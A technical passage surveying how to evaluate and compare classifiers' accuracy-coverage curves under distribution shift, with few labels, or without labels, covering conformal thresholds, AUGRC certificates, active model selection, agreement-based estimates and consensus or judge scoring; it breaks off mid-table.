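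All these guarantees assume that calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution. Suppose 90% of the accepted images in a calibration set are easy, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 5%. The overall error rate is 0.95%. If half of the accepted images are hard after deployment, the error rate rises to 2.75%, although the model and threshold are unchanged. More calibration data from the old source would not reveal this increase.

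Small differences between the calibration and test data may do little harm. The deferring judge still met its targets in more than 90% of splits when the two sets contained answers from different chatbots, though its coverage at the 80% target fell from 79.1% to 72.1%.

Larger changes can make a threshold useless. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) calibrated thresholds on clean ImageNet photographs and applied them to corrupted ones. The system used conformal prediction, so it returned a set of possible classes for each image. An empty set amounts to withholding an answer, and dividing the share of sets that contained the true class by the share that were not empty gives a rough equivalent of selective accuracy:

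| Corruption (severity from 1 to 5) | Empty sets | Non-empty sets with the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3 | 6% | 90% |
| Fog, 5 | 26% | 49% |
| Elastic distortion, 5 | 16% | 32% |
| Contrast, 5 | 76% | 22% |

Under extreme contrast changes, the system at least withheld most answers, so an operator would notice the fall in coverage. Elastic distortion is more dangerous because the system still answered 84% of the time, and about two thirds of those answers left out the true class.

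Returning larger sets doesn't necessarily help. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested classifiers whose prediction sets were meant to include the true class 90% of the time. Averaged over three kinds of corruption at the highest severity, CLIP's sets included it 87% of the time and SigLIP's only 70%. Under the heaviest noise, the average set contained 146 to 271 classes, depending on the classifier.

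If the mix of inputs has changed but each kind of input still has the same error rate, the evaluator can reweight the calibration data. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that this restores the guarantee if each item's weight is its kind's share of the new inputs divided by its kind's share of the calibration data. In the example above, each hard image would get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each easy one 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate these weights.

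That estimation can greatly reduce how often a method can certify a threshold, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Certify or Refuse*. They required both a cap on risk and a floor on coverage, and tested several methods in 1,024 simulated settings with shifted inputs. Choosing thresholds from estimates without a safety margin produced statistically significant violations in 662 settings. Their method, which gives no threshold when it can't certify both requirements, had no violations. It certified 583 settings when given the true weights, but only 8 when it estimated them. It also gave no threshold in a test on real data, with calibration on questions about Wikipedia articles and deployment on questions about news.

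Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, also certify both requirements together, but only for data from the same distribution.

A team that can label data from the new source doesn't need weights. If it keeps its threshold fixed and checks a random sample of the answers accepted after deployment, it also doesn't need to correct for searching over several thresholds. If 299 checked answers contain no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted answers from the new source is below 1%.

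## How many labels a comparison needs

A team can check one model's error rate at one threshold with about 300 labels. Comparing two models by the area under their curves can take thousands, because the area depends on where each error falls in the confidence ranking. Kuboyama worked out how many labels such a comparison needs on a pool, a fixed set of test items that nobody has labelled yet. Every model has already run on the pool, so the evaluator knows all the predictions and confidence ranks. The evaluator wants to prove which model has the lowest AUGRC on the pool with as few labels as possible. AUGRC is the share of all items that are accepted errors, averaged over every coverage level.

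The smallest example has two items and two models, P and Q. Both models predict class 0 for both items, but P is more confident about item 1 and Q about item 2. If only item 1 is really class 1, P's AUGRC is 0.375 and Q's is 0.125. If only item 2 is really class 1, the two values swap. The evaluator therefore can't tell which model ranks higher without reading a label, even though the predictions are identical, but one label may be enough. If item 1 is class 0, P can't score worse than Q, because the only possible error is on item 2, which P ranked last.

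Ranking models by accuracy requires labels only for the items on which they disagree, because when all the models make the same prediction, they are all right or all wrong. But AUGRC counts an error more heavily the earlier a model accepts it, so an error that two models share can raise one model's AUGRC more than the other's.

### Bounding the difference between two models

Kuboyama's method treats each model's AUGRC as a weighted sum of unknown labels:

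1. Weight each item by its rank, from 2n − 1 for the most confident of the n items down to 1 for the least, in steps of 2. A model's AUGRC is the total weight of its errors divided by 2n². In the ten-item example, model A's errors have weights of 17 and 1, which gives 18/200 = 0.09.
2. Write each error in terms of the label y, which is 0 or 1. The error is y if the model predicts 0, and 1 − y if it predicts 1.
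3. Subtract Q's weighted sum from P's, which leaves one coefficient for each label.
4. Find the range of the difference. Setting every unread label to the value that makes the difference smaller gives the lower bound, and the opposite values give the upper bound.
5. Read a label, insert its value and update the range. Stop when one model beats every rival, or wins the tie-break, whatever the unread labels turn out to be.

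The stopping rule uses no probabilities, so the evaluator can read labels in any order and use earlier labels to choose the next item. No rule that guarantees the right answer could stop sooner, because until this one stops, the unread labels could still decide which model wins.

Kuboyama's four-item example shows the method at work. P ranks the items 1, 2, 3, 4 and Q ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3.

| Item | P's weight | Q's weight | P predicts | Q predicts | Coefficient | True label |
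|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | +4 | 0 |

P's sum minus Q's is 2y₁ − 2y₂ − 4y₃ + 4y₄. Ties go to P, so Q wins only if the difference is above zero. The evaluator reads the labels with the largest coefficients first:

| Labels read | Possible difference |
|---|---|
| None | −6 to 6 |
| Item 3 | −2 to 6 |
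| Items 3 and 4 | −2 to 2 |
| Items 3, 4 and 1 | 0 to 2 |
| All four | 2 |

The labels of items 3 and 4 are enough to show that the models tie on accuracy, because each model gets one of these items wrong and both give the same answers on the other two. Either model could still have the lower AUGRC. To prove that Q does, the evaluator also needs the labels of both other items.

A simpler method would find the best and worst possible AUGRC for each model separately and stop labelling when the two ranges no longer overlap. This is valid but uses more labels than necessary, because it allows for an item being right for P and wrong for Q even when both models made the same prediction. On six of Kuboyama's datasets, it needed 99.4% of the labels on average, compared with 85.2% for the method that uses the range of the difference in AUGRC, when both methods read the labels in the same order.

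### Three different label counts

The four-item example has three answers to the question of how many labels it needs:

- **Two labels are the least that could be enough, as the evaluator can tell in advance.** Reading a label raises the lower bound either by the full size of its coefficient or not at all. To prove that Q wins, the bound has to rise by 7, from −6 to 1. The largest coefficients have sizes 4 and 4, so one label can't do it. Proving that P wins also takes at least two.
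- **Three labels would have been enough in hindsight.** Items 1, 2 and 3 raise the bound by 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Item 4 adds nothing, and no two items reach 7.
- **Four labels were read by the evaluator,** who couldn't know in advance that item 4 would be useless.

When comparing three or more models, one set of labels has to be large enough to prove that the best model beats every rival. Kuboyama compared three confidence scores on one image classifier and found that proving the best score beats one rival would take 3,949 labels, and proving it beats the other would take 3,109. Proving that it beats both would take about 6,690.

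Kuboyama also proved that, as the pool grows, the three counts approach a quarter, a half and all of the pool if two models make identical predictions, rank the items in independent random orders, and make errors unrelated to confidence.

The quarter comes from the gaps between an item's two ranks. Let u and v be its positions in the two orders as fractions of the pool. The size of its coefficient is proportional to |u − v|, which averages 1/3. A share (1 − s)² of the items has a gap larger than s, and these items contribute

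1/3 − s² + 2s³/3

to the average. At s = 1/2, this is a quarter of the items, and they contribute 1/6, half of the total. Half is also what a proof requires. Both models use the same set of ranks, so the positive and negative coefficients cancel, and the lower bound starts at minus half of their total size. Even if every label raised the bound, the evaluator would need the quarter of items with the largest gaps.

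In practice, only about half of the labels raise the winner's bound, and together those labels raise it barely more than the proof requires. Even a set chosen with hindsight therefore needs nearly all of them, which is about half the pool. An evaluator who can't tell beforehand which labels will be useful has to read almost all the labels in the pool, whatever order they read them in.

In these last two results, errors are unrelated to confidence, so both confidence scores are useless and neither model is really better. With 10,000 items and an error rate of 10%, both AUGRCs would be about 0.05 and would typically differ by about 0.0012. Proving which is lower takes nearly every label, even though a difference this small hardly matters.

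The first result is less sensitive to this assumption. Kuboyama simulated pairs of orders with increasing correlation, and the minimum fell only from 25% of the pool to 20.4% at a correlation of 0.99. Shrinking all the gaps reduces the amount to prove and each label's contribution together, so it doesn't make an exact proof easier.

When two confidence scores rank the same predictions, their AUGRCs can differ by at most half the average gap in rank, measured as a fraction of the pool. If the scores rank items an average of 1% of the pool apart, their AUGRCs can't differ by more than 0.005. An evaluator who would ignore a difference that small needs no labels to choose between them.

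### Experiments with trained models

Kuboyama tested the method in 108 comparisons on nine small two-class datasets. Each comparison had four or eight models of the same type, either decision trees or logistic regressions, that used different subsets of the input features. The evaluation pools had between 54 and 5,706 items.

On average, at least two models disagreed on 21% of the items. The labels for these items were enough to settle the accuracy comparison in all 108 cases, but the AUGRC comparison in none. Proving which model had the best AUGRC required labels for a further 41% to 42% of the pool, all on items where the models agreed. The result was almost the same with a second way of choosing the features, where the labels for items with disagreement were enough to settle the AUGRC comparison in one of 54 cases.

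The calculation made before labelling ruled out a budget of 10% of the pool in all 108 comparisons, 20% in 96, 25% in 34 and 30% in 11. A budget that it doesn't rule out may still be too small. The calculation needs only the predictions and ranks, so an evaluator can run it before hiring anyone to label data.

Kuboyama then compared three confidence scores (the highest class probability, entropy and the margin between the top two classes) on ten pretrained image classifiers. Each classifier had a pool of 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The scores didn't change the predictions, so every label concerned an item on which the candidates agreed. The table gives the share of the pool for each count:

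| Setting | Minimum known in advance | Enough in hindsight | Actually read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders, very large pool | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 108 comparisons (averages) | 24.5% | 56–57% | 80% |
| Ten image classifiers (range) | 13–24% | 34–67% | 68–91% |

The 80% is for the best of seven reading orders. Reading at random took about 95%.

An evaluator who accepts a near-winner needs fewer labels. On the image classifiers, proving that a score was within 0.0005 of the best AUGRC took 50% to 67% of the labels. A classifier with 93% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.92 has an AUGRC of about 0.008, and a change of 0.0005 in its AUGRC corresponds to a change of less than 0.01 in failure AUROC, which few users would notice. If the labels run out before any model is proven close enough to the best, the evaluator can choose the model with the smallest worst-case excess AUGRC over its rivals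 and report that excess.

Knowing the coverage in advance can save far more labels. The method works for any measure that adds up errors with weights fixed in advance, including AURC and selective risk at one coverage. At a single coverage, accepted items all have the same weight and withheld items have none, so an item that both models accept with the same prediction cancels out. Suppose two scores for the same predictions each accept 80% of a pool of 10,000 items, and 78% of the pool is accepted by both. Only the 400 items that one accepts and the other withholds can affect the comparison.

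### Certainty or a statistical estimate

Kuboyama's certificates allow for every possible pattern of unread labels. If an evaluator has read 5,000 of 10,000 labels and found that 10% of the corresponding predictions were wrong, the calculation still allows for all the remaining predictions to be wrong. If the labels read were a random sample, the evaluator could make the more useful inference that the unread items probably resemble the ones already read.

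The evaluator can label only a sample of items but take each item's rank from the whole pool, since ranking needs no labels. This avoids the bias that *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* found when items are ranked only within a small sample. The difference in AUGRC between two models is then the average over items of the difference between their weighted errors. If these per-item differences have standard deviation σ, a sample of m items estimates their average with a standard error of about σ/√m.

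Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

m = (2.8 × σ / difference)².

Suppose two scores rank the same 10,000 predictions, of which 10% are wrong. One score ranks the wrong predictions 5 percentage points higher on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points. The AUGRCs differ by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and σ is about 0.035, so a sample of about 385 labels is enough. A certificate would need at least 2,400 labels if the gaps over the whole pool are roughly normally distributed. In a pool of a million predictions, a certificate would need at least 240,000 labels, but the sample would still need about 385.

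A test on this sample would miss this difference one time in five, and it would find a difference between two equally good scores one time in twenty. These rates assume that the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance. Checking after every label and stopping at the first significant result produces more false positives, unless the test accounts for repeated checks.

Small differences still require many labels, even with random sampling. If the difference were 0.0005 with the same σ, the evaluator would need about 7,900 of the 10,000 labels.

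A certificate identifies the winner only on the pool, but most users want the model that will do better on future inputs, and the pool is a sample of those. In the example, even all 10,000 labels would leave a standard error of 0.00035, so a lead below about 0.0007 could be due to the choice of pool. An exact certificate makes sense when the pool contains every input of interest, such as an archive that a library will label once. Otherwise, proving the winner of a very close comparison uses labels on a difference that may not hold on future inputs.

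Large test sets often fail to separate closely matched models, even on accuracy. Kotawala examined the top ten language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions, and found the test too small to reliably detect four of the nine gaps between models ranked next to each other.

### Choosing which items to label

Evaluators can often do better than random sampling by labelling the most informative items. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012), in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, derived the sampling probabilities that give a test the best chance of detecting a difference between two models. Their method favours items on which the models' losses probably differ. To correct for this, an item with twice the usual chance of selection counts half as much. When the measure is accuracy and nothing is known about the labels, the method samples only the items on which the models disagree.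 In experiments with two models, it needed 70% to 90% fewer labels.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) adds a guarantee that holds however often the evaluator checks the results. The method tests whether updating a model would lower its accuracy by more than a set tolerance. The number of labels grows with (disagreement rate / tolerance)², apart from logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the size of the pool. With a tolerance of one percentage point, testing harmless updates that changed more than 1% of predictions took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the evaluator labelled every item in turn. The main guarantee excludes losses that use confidence scores, so the saving doesn't carry over to AUGRC.

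Other methods try to find the most accurate of many models but give no formal guarantee. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, first treat the models' combined vote as a provisional label for each item and use these labels to estimate how often each model confuses one class with another. They then repeatedly label the item expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, updating the estimates each time. Fewer than 25 labels were enough to find a model within one percentage point of the best accuracy in over half of 26 tasks, and fewer than 100 were enough in over 80%.

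*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule that raises the probability of each model that gets a new label right. The rule needed up to 94% fewer labels than the best competing method. On a dataset whose inputs had shifted, however, it needed 24% more labels to get reliably within one point of the best accuracy. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) applies the same idea to models that generate text and reports needing up to 82% fewer labels.

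These savings depend on disagreement between predictions. The rule from Okanovic and colleagues uses only the predicted classes, so every label raises or lowers two confidence scores for the same classifier equally, and the rule can't choose between them. When Kuboyama used the rule's reading order to certify AUGRC comparisons, it needed labels for about 95% of the pool, no better than a random order. The rule was designed to find an accurate model, and this test provides little evidence of how well it does that.

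Active testing instead aims to estimate one model's loss precisely from few labels. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced the term. As *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a plain average over deliberately chosen items is biased, so the method reweights them. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) also uses predictions from another model to reduce the noise, and gives confidence intervals that become accurate as the sample grows. These methods suit a team that needs to know how good a model is. For choosing between models, Kay and colleagues found that running active testing on every candidate took far more labels than looking for the best one directly.

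For AUGRC, an evaluator can adapt the formula from Sawade and colleagues by replacing each loss with the error multiplied by its rank weight. If two scores share the same predictions and their AUGRCs are close, the best chance of selecting an item is roughly proportional to

|difference in rank| × √(probability that the prediction is wrong).

The evaluator would mostly label items that the two scores rank very differently and that the model has probably got wrong. The model's own confidence can supply the probabilities of error. If these are inaccurate, the evaluator will need more labels, but the reweighted estimate still approaches the true value as the sample grows, provided that every item whose ranks differ has some chance of selection.

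## Comparing models when there are no ground-truth labels

An evaluator who has no labels can rank models only by assuming something about their errors. Kuboyama's two-item example shows why, since the unread labels there decide which model ranks higher even though both models make the same predictions. Papers use "label-free" for several different things:

- **A confidence signal that needs no labels.** It gives a system an order in which to accept answers. Drawing the accuracy-coverage curve still takes true labels.
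- **An estimate of the curve that needs no labels.** The evaluator infers selective accuracy from the models' confidence or from how often the models agree.
- **A curve scored against substitute labels.** The evaluator marks each answer against a consensus of models, or against one trusted model, and treats the marks as if they were true.

### Cross-model disagreement

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a signal for language models that are confidently wrong. One model, the generator, answers a question. Another model, the verifier, then processes the question and answer together and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. Cross-model perplexity is

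exp(−average log probability of the answer's tokens).

If the verifier gives every token in an answer a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 100, which suggests a mistake in the answer. The system accepts the answers with the lowest perplexity first.

Gorbett and Jana tested pairs of small open models on several benchmarks, including 15 pairs on MMLU and 15 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They compared the signal with the entropy of the generator's own probabilities. The areas given below are for accuracy-coverage curves, in percent, averaged over the 15 pairs.

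| Benchmark | Area with a random ordering (generators' mean accuracy) | Area with own entropy | Area with cross-model perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43 | 53.1 | 60.4 |
| GSM8K | 36 | 40.3 | 42.5 |

On MMLU, the signal improves on a random ordering by 17 points, compared with 10 for entropy. With OLMo-7B as generator and Qwen-7B as verifier, the signal had a failure AUROC of 0.90, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than chance at 0.50. On GSM8K the gain is small. Having the verifier answer the question itself and checking whether the two answers match worked better there (a failure AUROC of 0.90 against 0.62), but takes much more computing time.

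The signal fails when both models make the same mistakes. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia questions with a supporting text, the failure AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. In every pair the verifier was at least as accurate as the generator, so the results don't show what happens with a weaker verifier.

Gorbett and Jana needed the true answers to calculate all of these figures. Someone who applies the signal to unlabelled questions can use it to decide which answers to accept first, but cannot calculate accuracy at any coverage and so cannot rank the models.

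### Estimating the curve from confidence

If a model is calibrated, the expected accuracy of its k most confident answers is their mean confidence:

estimated aₖ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k,

where sᵢ is the i-th highest confidence. This gives a whole curve without labels, but the calibration has to hold at every level of confidence and on the data in question.

Estimating accuracy from mean confidence favors overconfident models. Suppose an overconfident model has a mean confidence of 0.95 but is right 80% of the time, while a calibrated model has a mean confidence of 0.85 and is right 85% of the time. The estimate puts the overconfident model ten points ahead when it is actually five points behind. A developer could also raise a model's rank by lowering the temperature in temperature scaling, which increases every confidence without changing any predictions.

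The estimated curve can also be wrong even when the estimated overall accuracy is right. Suppose models A, B and C in the ten-item example all have the confidences 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.74, 0.68, 0.60 and 0.55. These average 0.80, which is the accuracy of A and C. All three models therefore have the same estimated curve, falling from 0.98 to 0.80, and the same estimated AUACC of 0.905. Their actual AUACCs are 0.797, 0.935 and 0.851. Ten items are too few to test calibration, but the same pattern in a large test set would cause the same failure. Because items are added from most to least confident, the estimated curve can never rise, so it can't reveal a confident error like A's at position 2.

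Average thresholded confidence is a popular alternative that uses old labelled data to estimate accuracy on new items. If a model was right on 80% of the old items, the evaluator finds the confidence threshold that 80% of them exceeded. If only 72% of the new items exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 72%. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues show in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that this estimate depends only on how the confidence score orders the items. The method doesn't help estimate the accuracy-coverage curve, because counting every item above the threshold as right and every item below it as wrong would give every model an ideal ordering.

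Recalibrating on labelled data reduces the error but may not remove it. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that, in a test on artificially altered CIFAR-10 images, estimates of class-level performance from raw confidence were off by 40 points on average. Temperature scaling reduced this to 22 points, and fitting a separate temperature for each class reduced it to 12.

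### Recalibrating for new data

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, recalibrate a model specifically for the new data. Their method, PAPE, needs labelled reference data from before the change and has three steps:

1. Train a separate classifier to tell the new inputs from the reference inputs. If it gives a reference input a probability h of being new, that input gets a weight of h/(1 − h), multiplied by the ratio of reference inputs to new ones. With equal numbers of each, an input with h = 0.8 has a weight of 4.
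2. Recalibrate the model's confidence on the weighted reference data, so that the inputs most like the new ones count most.
3. Apply the recalibrated confidence to the new inputs and average the resulting probabilities of being right.

PAPE was tested on US census data with 959 combinations of dataset and model. For each combination, performance was estimated on successive batches of 2,000 people. The table gives the average error of these estimates, in standard errors of the true figure for a batch of that size.

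| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing has changed | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Recalibrate without weights | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Weight the old labels, without recalibrating | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Even with no real change in accuracy, random variation between batches would give the "nothing has changed" estimate an error of about 0.8, so PAPE's 0.97 is good. Its lead over the two simpler methods just above it is small. These tests look at one model's overall performance at a time, so they don't show how often PAPE would rank two models' curves correctly.

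Białek and colleagues prove that the error in estimated accuracy is at most α, the model's average calibration error on the new data after recalibration. If the recalibration keeps the items in their original order, the same argument limits the error in selective accuracy at coverage c to α/c, because all of the calibration error could fall on the accepted items. With α = 0.02, the estimate is within 2 points at full coverage but could be 20 points off at coverage 0.1. Averaging this limit over all coverages (and capping it at 1) gives α(1 − ln α), so the estimated AUACC could be off by almost 0.10. AUGRC has a tighter limit, since the error in generalized risk is at most α at every coverage. A comparison of two models is subject to the errors in both estimates. The evaluator can't measure α without labels from the new data.

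PAPE assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. It also assumes that the reference data contain every kind of input that appears in the new data, because it can't reweight examples that are missing. The weights become harder to estimate as the number of input features grows, so PAPE suits tabular data better than images or text.

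Unlabelled data can't confirm the covariate-shift assumption. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that a method that gives the right answer under covariate shift must give a wrong one under label shift, where the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. Suppose a model calls an image abnormal whenever it contains a dark spot. In the old data, half the images are abnormal, and spots appear in 90% of abnormal images and 30% of normal ones, so the model is right 80% of the time. In the new data, only 42% of images have spots. Two explanations fit:

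| Explanation | Accuracy of "abnormal" | Accuracy of "normal" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: a spot is as strong a sign of abnormality as before | 75% | 87.5% | 82% |
| Label shift: only 20% of the images are now abnormal | 43% | 97% | 74% |

The unlabelled images look identical in both cases. Labelling a few dozen of the images with spots would settle the matter.

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) found that plain average confidence beat more complex estimators in many simulated cases of covariate shift, and that the best estimator depended heavily on the case. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports results 30% to 70% better than its baselines, particularly under the more harmful shifts.

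### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Models that are usually right tend to agree with each other, so agreement carries information about accuracy. Suppose models X, Y and Z choose between two classes and make errors independently. X and Y agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with accuracies p their rate of agreement is

a(X,Y) = p(X)p(Y) + (1 − p(X))(1 − p(Y)).

Let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that is always right. Substituting and rearranging gives

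2a(X,Y) − 1 = d(X) × d(Y).

Suppose X and Y agree on 74% of items, X and Z on 66%, and Y and Z on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve X and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves d(X)²:

d(X)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So d(X) = 0.8, d(Y) = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and d(Z) = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, which correspond to accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The negative square root gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which fit the agreement rates equally well, so the evaluator also has to assume the models are better than chance.

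Even when the assumptions hold, unlabelled items give much less information than labelled ones. With 1,000 unlabelled items, the standard error of X's estimated accuracy is about 0.025, the same as with 145 labelled items. The evaluator can estimate a curve by repeating the calculation on the items that a model accepts at each coverage. Each calculation uses fewer items, and the errors must be independent within every accepted set.

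Shared errors inflate the estimates, because the formula treats agreement as evidence of correctness. Suppose X, Y and Z all give the wrong answer on the same 10% of items, perhaps because of the same misleading clue, and perform as before on the rest. Their agreement rates rise to 0.766, 0.694 and 0.658 while their accuracies fall. In another case, X's errors stay independent, but Y and Z are wrong together on 14% of items instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent.

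| Case | X: true, estimated | Y: true, estimated | Z: true, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| All three share errors | 0.81, 0.90 | 0.72, 0.83 | 0.63, 0.74 |
| Only Y and Z share errors | 0.90, 0.76 | 0.80, 0.96 | 0.70, 0.81 |

When all three models share errors equally, the estimates are 9 to 11 points too high, but the ranking is still correct. When only Y and Z share errors, the best model is ranked last.

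### How often language models share errors

Independence of errors is a poor assumption for language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

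Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company, architecture and size where they had the data. Choosing models from different companies therefore only partly protects against shared errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

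More recent tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of any such correlation arises because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong.

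### Adding a few labels to many unlabelled items

Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, avoid the independence assumption with semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME). It treats each item as a point whose coordinates are the scores that all the classifiers give it. Items of the same true class should form a cloud of such points, and the method estimates the clouds:

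1. Give every unlabelled item a provisional class, drawn according to the classifiers' average probabilities.
2. For each class, estimate how the combined scores are distributed, using a smoothed histogram.
3. Use these distributions to update each unlabelled item's probability of belonging to each class. Labelled items keep their true class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (1,000 in the experiments).
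5. Draw a label for each unlabelled item from its final probabilities, compute the performance measure, and average the result over many draws.

The method models all the scores together, so it allows the classifiers' errors to be correlated. It assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution and that the clouds separate the true classes. If every classifier confidently classifies the same kind of tumour as healthy tissue, those tumours fall in the healthy cloud, and 20 labels are unlikely to reveal the error.

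Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on five two-class tasks, including predicting hospital admissions and detecting toxic comments. Each test used 1,000 unlabelled items, and thousands of further labelled items supplied the true values. With 20 labels, SSME reduced the error to less than a fifth of that from the labels alone (by a factor of 5.1), averaged over tasks and four performance measures. The next best method managed a factor of 2.4. For accuracy, the average errors in percentage points were:

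| Labelled items | Labels alone | SSME |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

With 20 labels, SSME is much more accurate than using the labels alone, but its error hardly falls as labels are added, which suggests that most of the remaining error is bias from the fitted clouds. With 100 labels, using the labels alone was already more accurate than SSME on one of the five tasks, predicting which molecules inhibit a coronavirus. The same happened on a news-classification task with language models, with errors of 2.7 points for labels alone and 3.4 for SSME.

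The performance measures were accuracy, calibration error, the ordinary ROC area for separating the classes, and the precision-recall area. None is an area under an accuracy-coverage curve. SSME can estimate any measure computed from scores and labels, so an evaluator could calculate AUACC or AUGRC in step 5, but couldn't tell from the published errors how accurate the result would be.

### Scoring models against a consensus

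A simpler approach uses the majority answer for each item as the reference label. This favours models that resemble the majority. If three of four models are copies of each other, their shared answer is always the majority answer, so each copy scores 100%. A more accurate fourth model is marked wrong on every item that it answers correctly and the copies don't.

Shanmugam and colleagues' toxic-comment test shows the effect with seven real classifiers. Three had standard training, and the others used IRM or CORAL, methods meant to help models stay accurate when the data changes. The majority vote gave more weight to classifiers that did better on the 20 labelled items. Dawid–Skene is an older method that estimates the true labels and each classifier's error rates together. It assumes the classifiers' errors are independent. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

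| Classifiers | True accuracy | Against majority vote | Dawid–Skene | SSME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (three) | 92.2 | 91.4 | 95.2 | 93.6 |
| IRM (three) | 88.6 | 92.7 | 95.6 | 92.0 |
| CORAL (one) | 88.3 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 86.5 |

The majority vote and Dawid–Skene both rank the IRM classifiers first, although they are 3.5 points less accurate than those with standard training. Both also place CORAL far behind IRM, when the true difference is 0.3 points. This is probably largely because two closely related sets of classifiers shared IRM's mistakes, while CORAL had no similar classifiers to agree with it. SSME gets the order right but underestimates the lead of standard training, at 1.6 points, and still underestimates CORAL's accuracy.

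Using one strong model as the reference, or judge, introduces a similar bias. If the judge is 80% accurate, a perfect model would score 80% because it would agree with the judge only when the judge is right, while a copy of the judge would score 100%. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

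Adding voters doesn't necessarily help. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the majority vote were used as the answer key, the best model's correct answers would be marked wrong on at least 6.2% of the questions.

Areas under the curve add a further problem, because the effect of a wrong reference label depends on how confident each model was. Suppose that the ten-item example has two classes, and that A's error at position 2 and C's error at position 5 are on the same item, which happens to be the one B is most confident about. B is right about it, but A and C outvote B. All the other errors are on different items, so the consensus is right on nine items out of ten, more often than any of the three models. The areas are:

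| Model | AURC, true labels | AURC, consensus | AUGRC, true labels | AUGRC, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.203 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.065 | 0.358 | 0.045 | 0.140 |
| C | 0.149 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.045 |

One wrong reference label reverses the AURC ranking and moves B from first to last in the AUGRC ranking. A single label matters far less in a large test set, but consensus labels will be wrong wherever the same misleading clue appears. Removing ambiguous items helps with ordinary labelling mistakes, but it won't eliminate these errors if the evaluator identifies ambiguous items by disagreement between models.

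### Checking a consensus ranking against experts

Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, checked such rankings for ten systems that had judged whether documents were relevant to search queries. They ranked the systems without expert labels and compared the result with a ranking from 1,000 expert judgements. The rankings used ordinary measures at full coverage, not accuracy-coverage curves. The table shows the rank correlation with the expert ranking, where 1 means the same order. Specificity is the share of irrelevant documents that a system correctly rejects.

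| Source of reference labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
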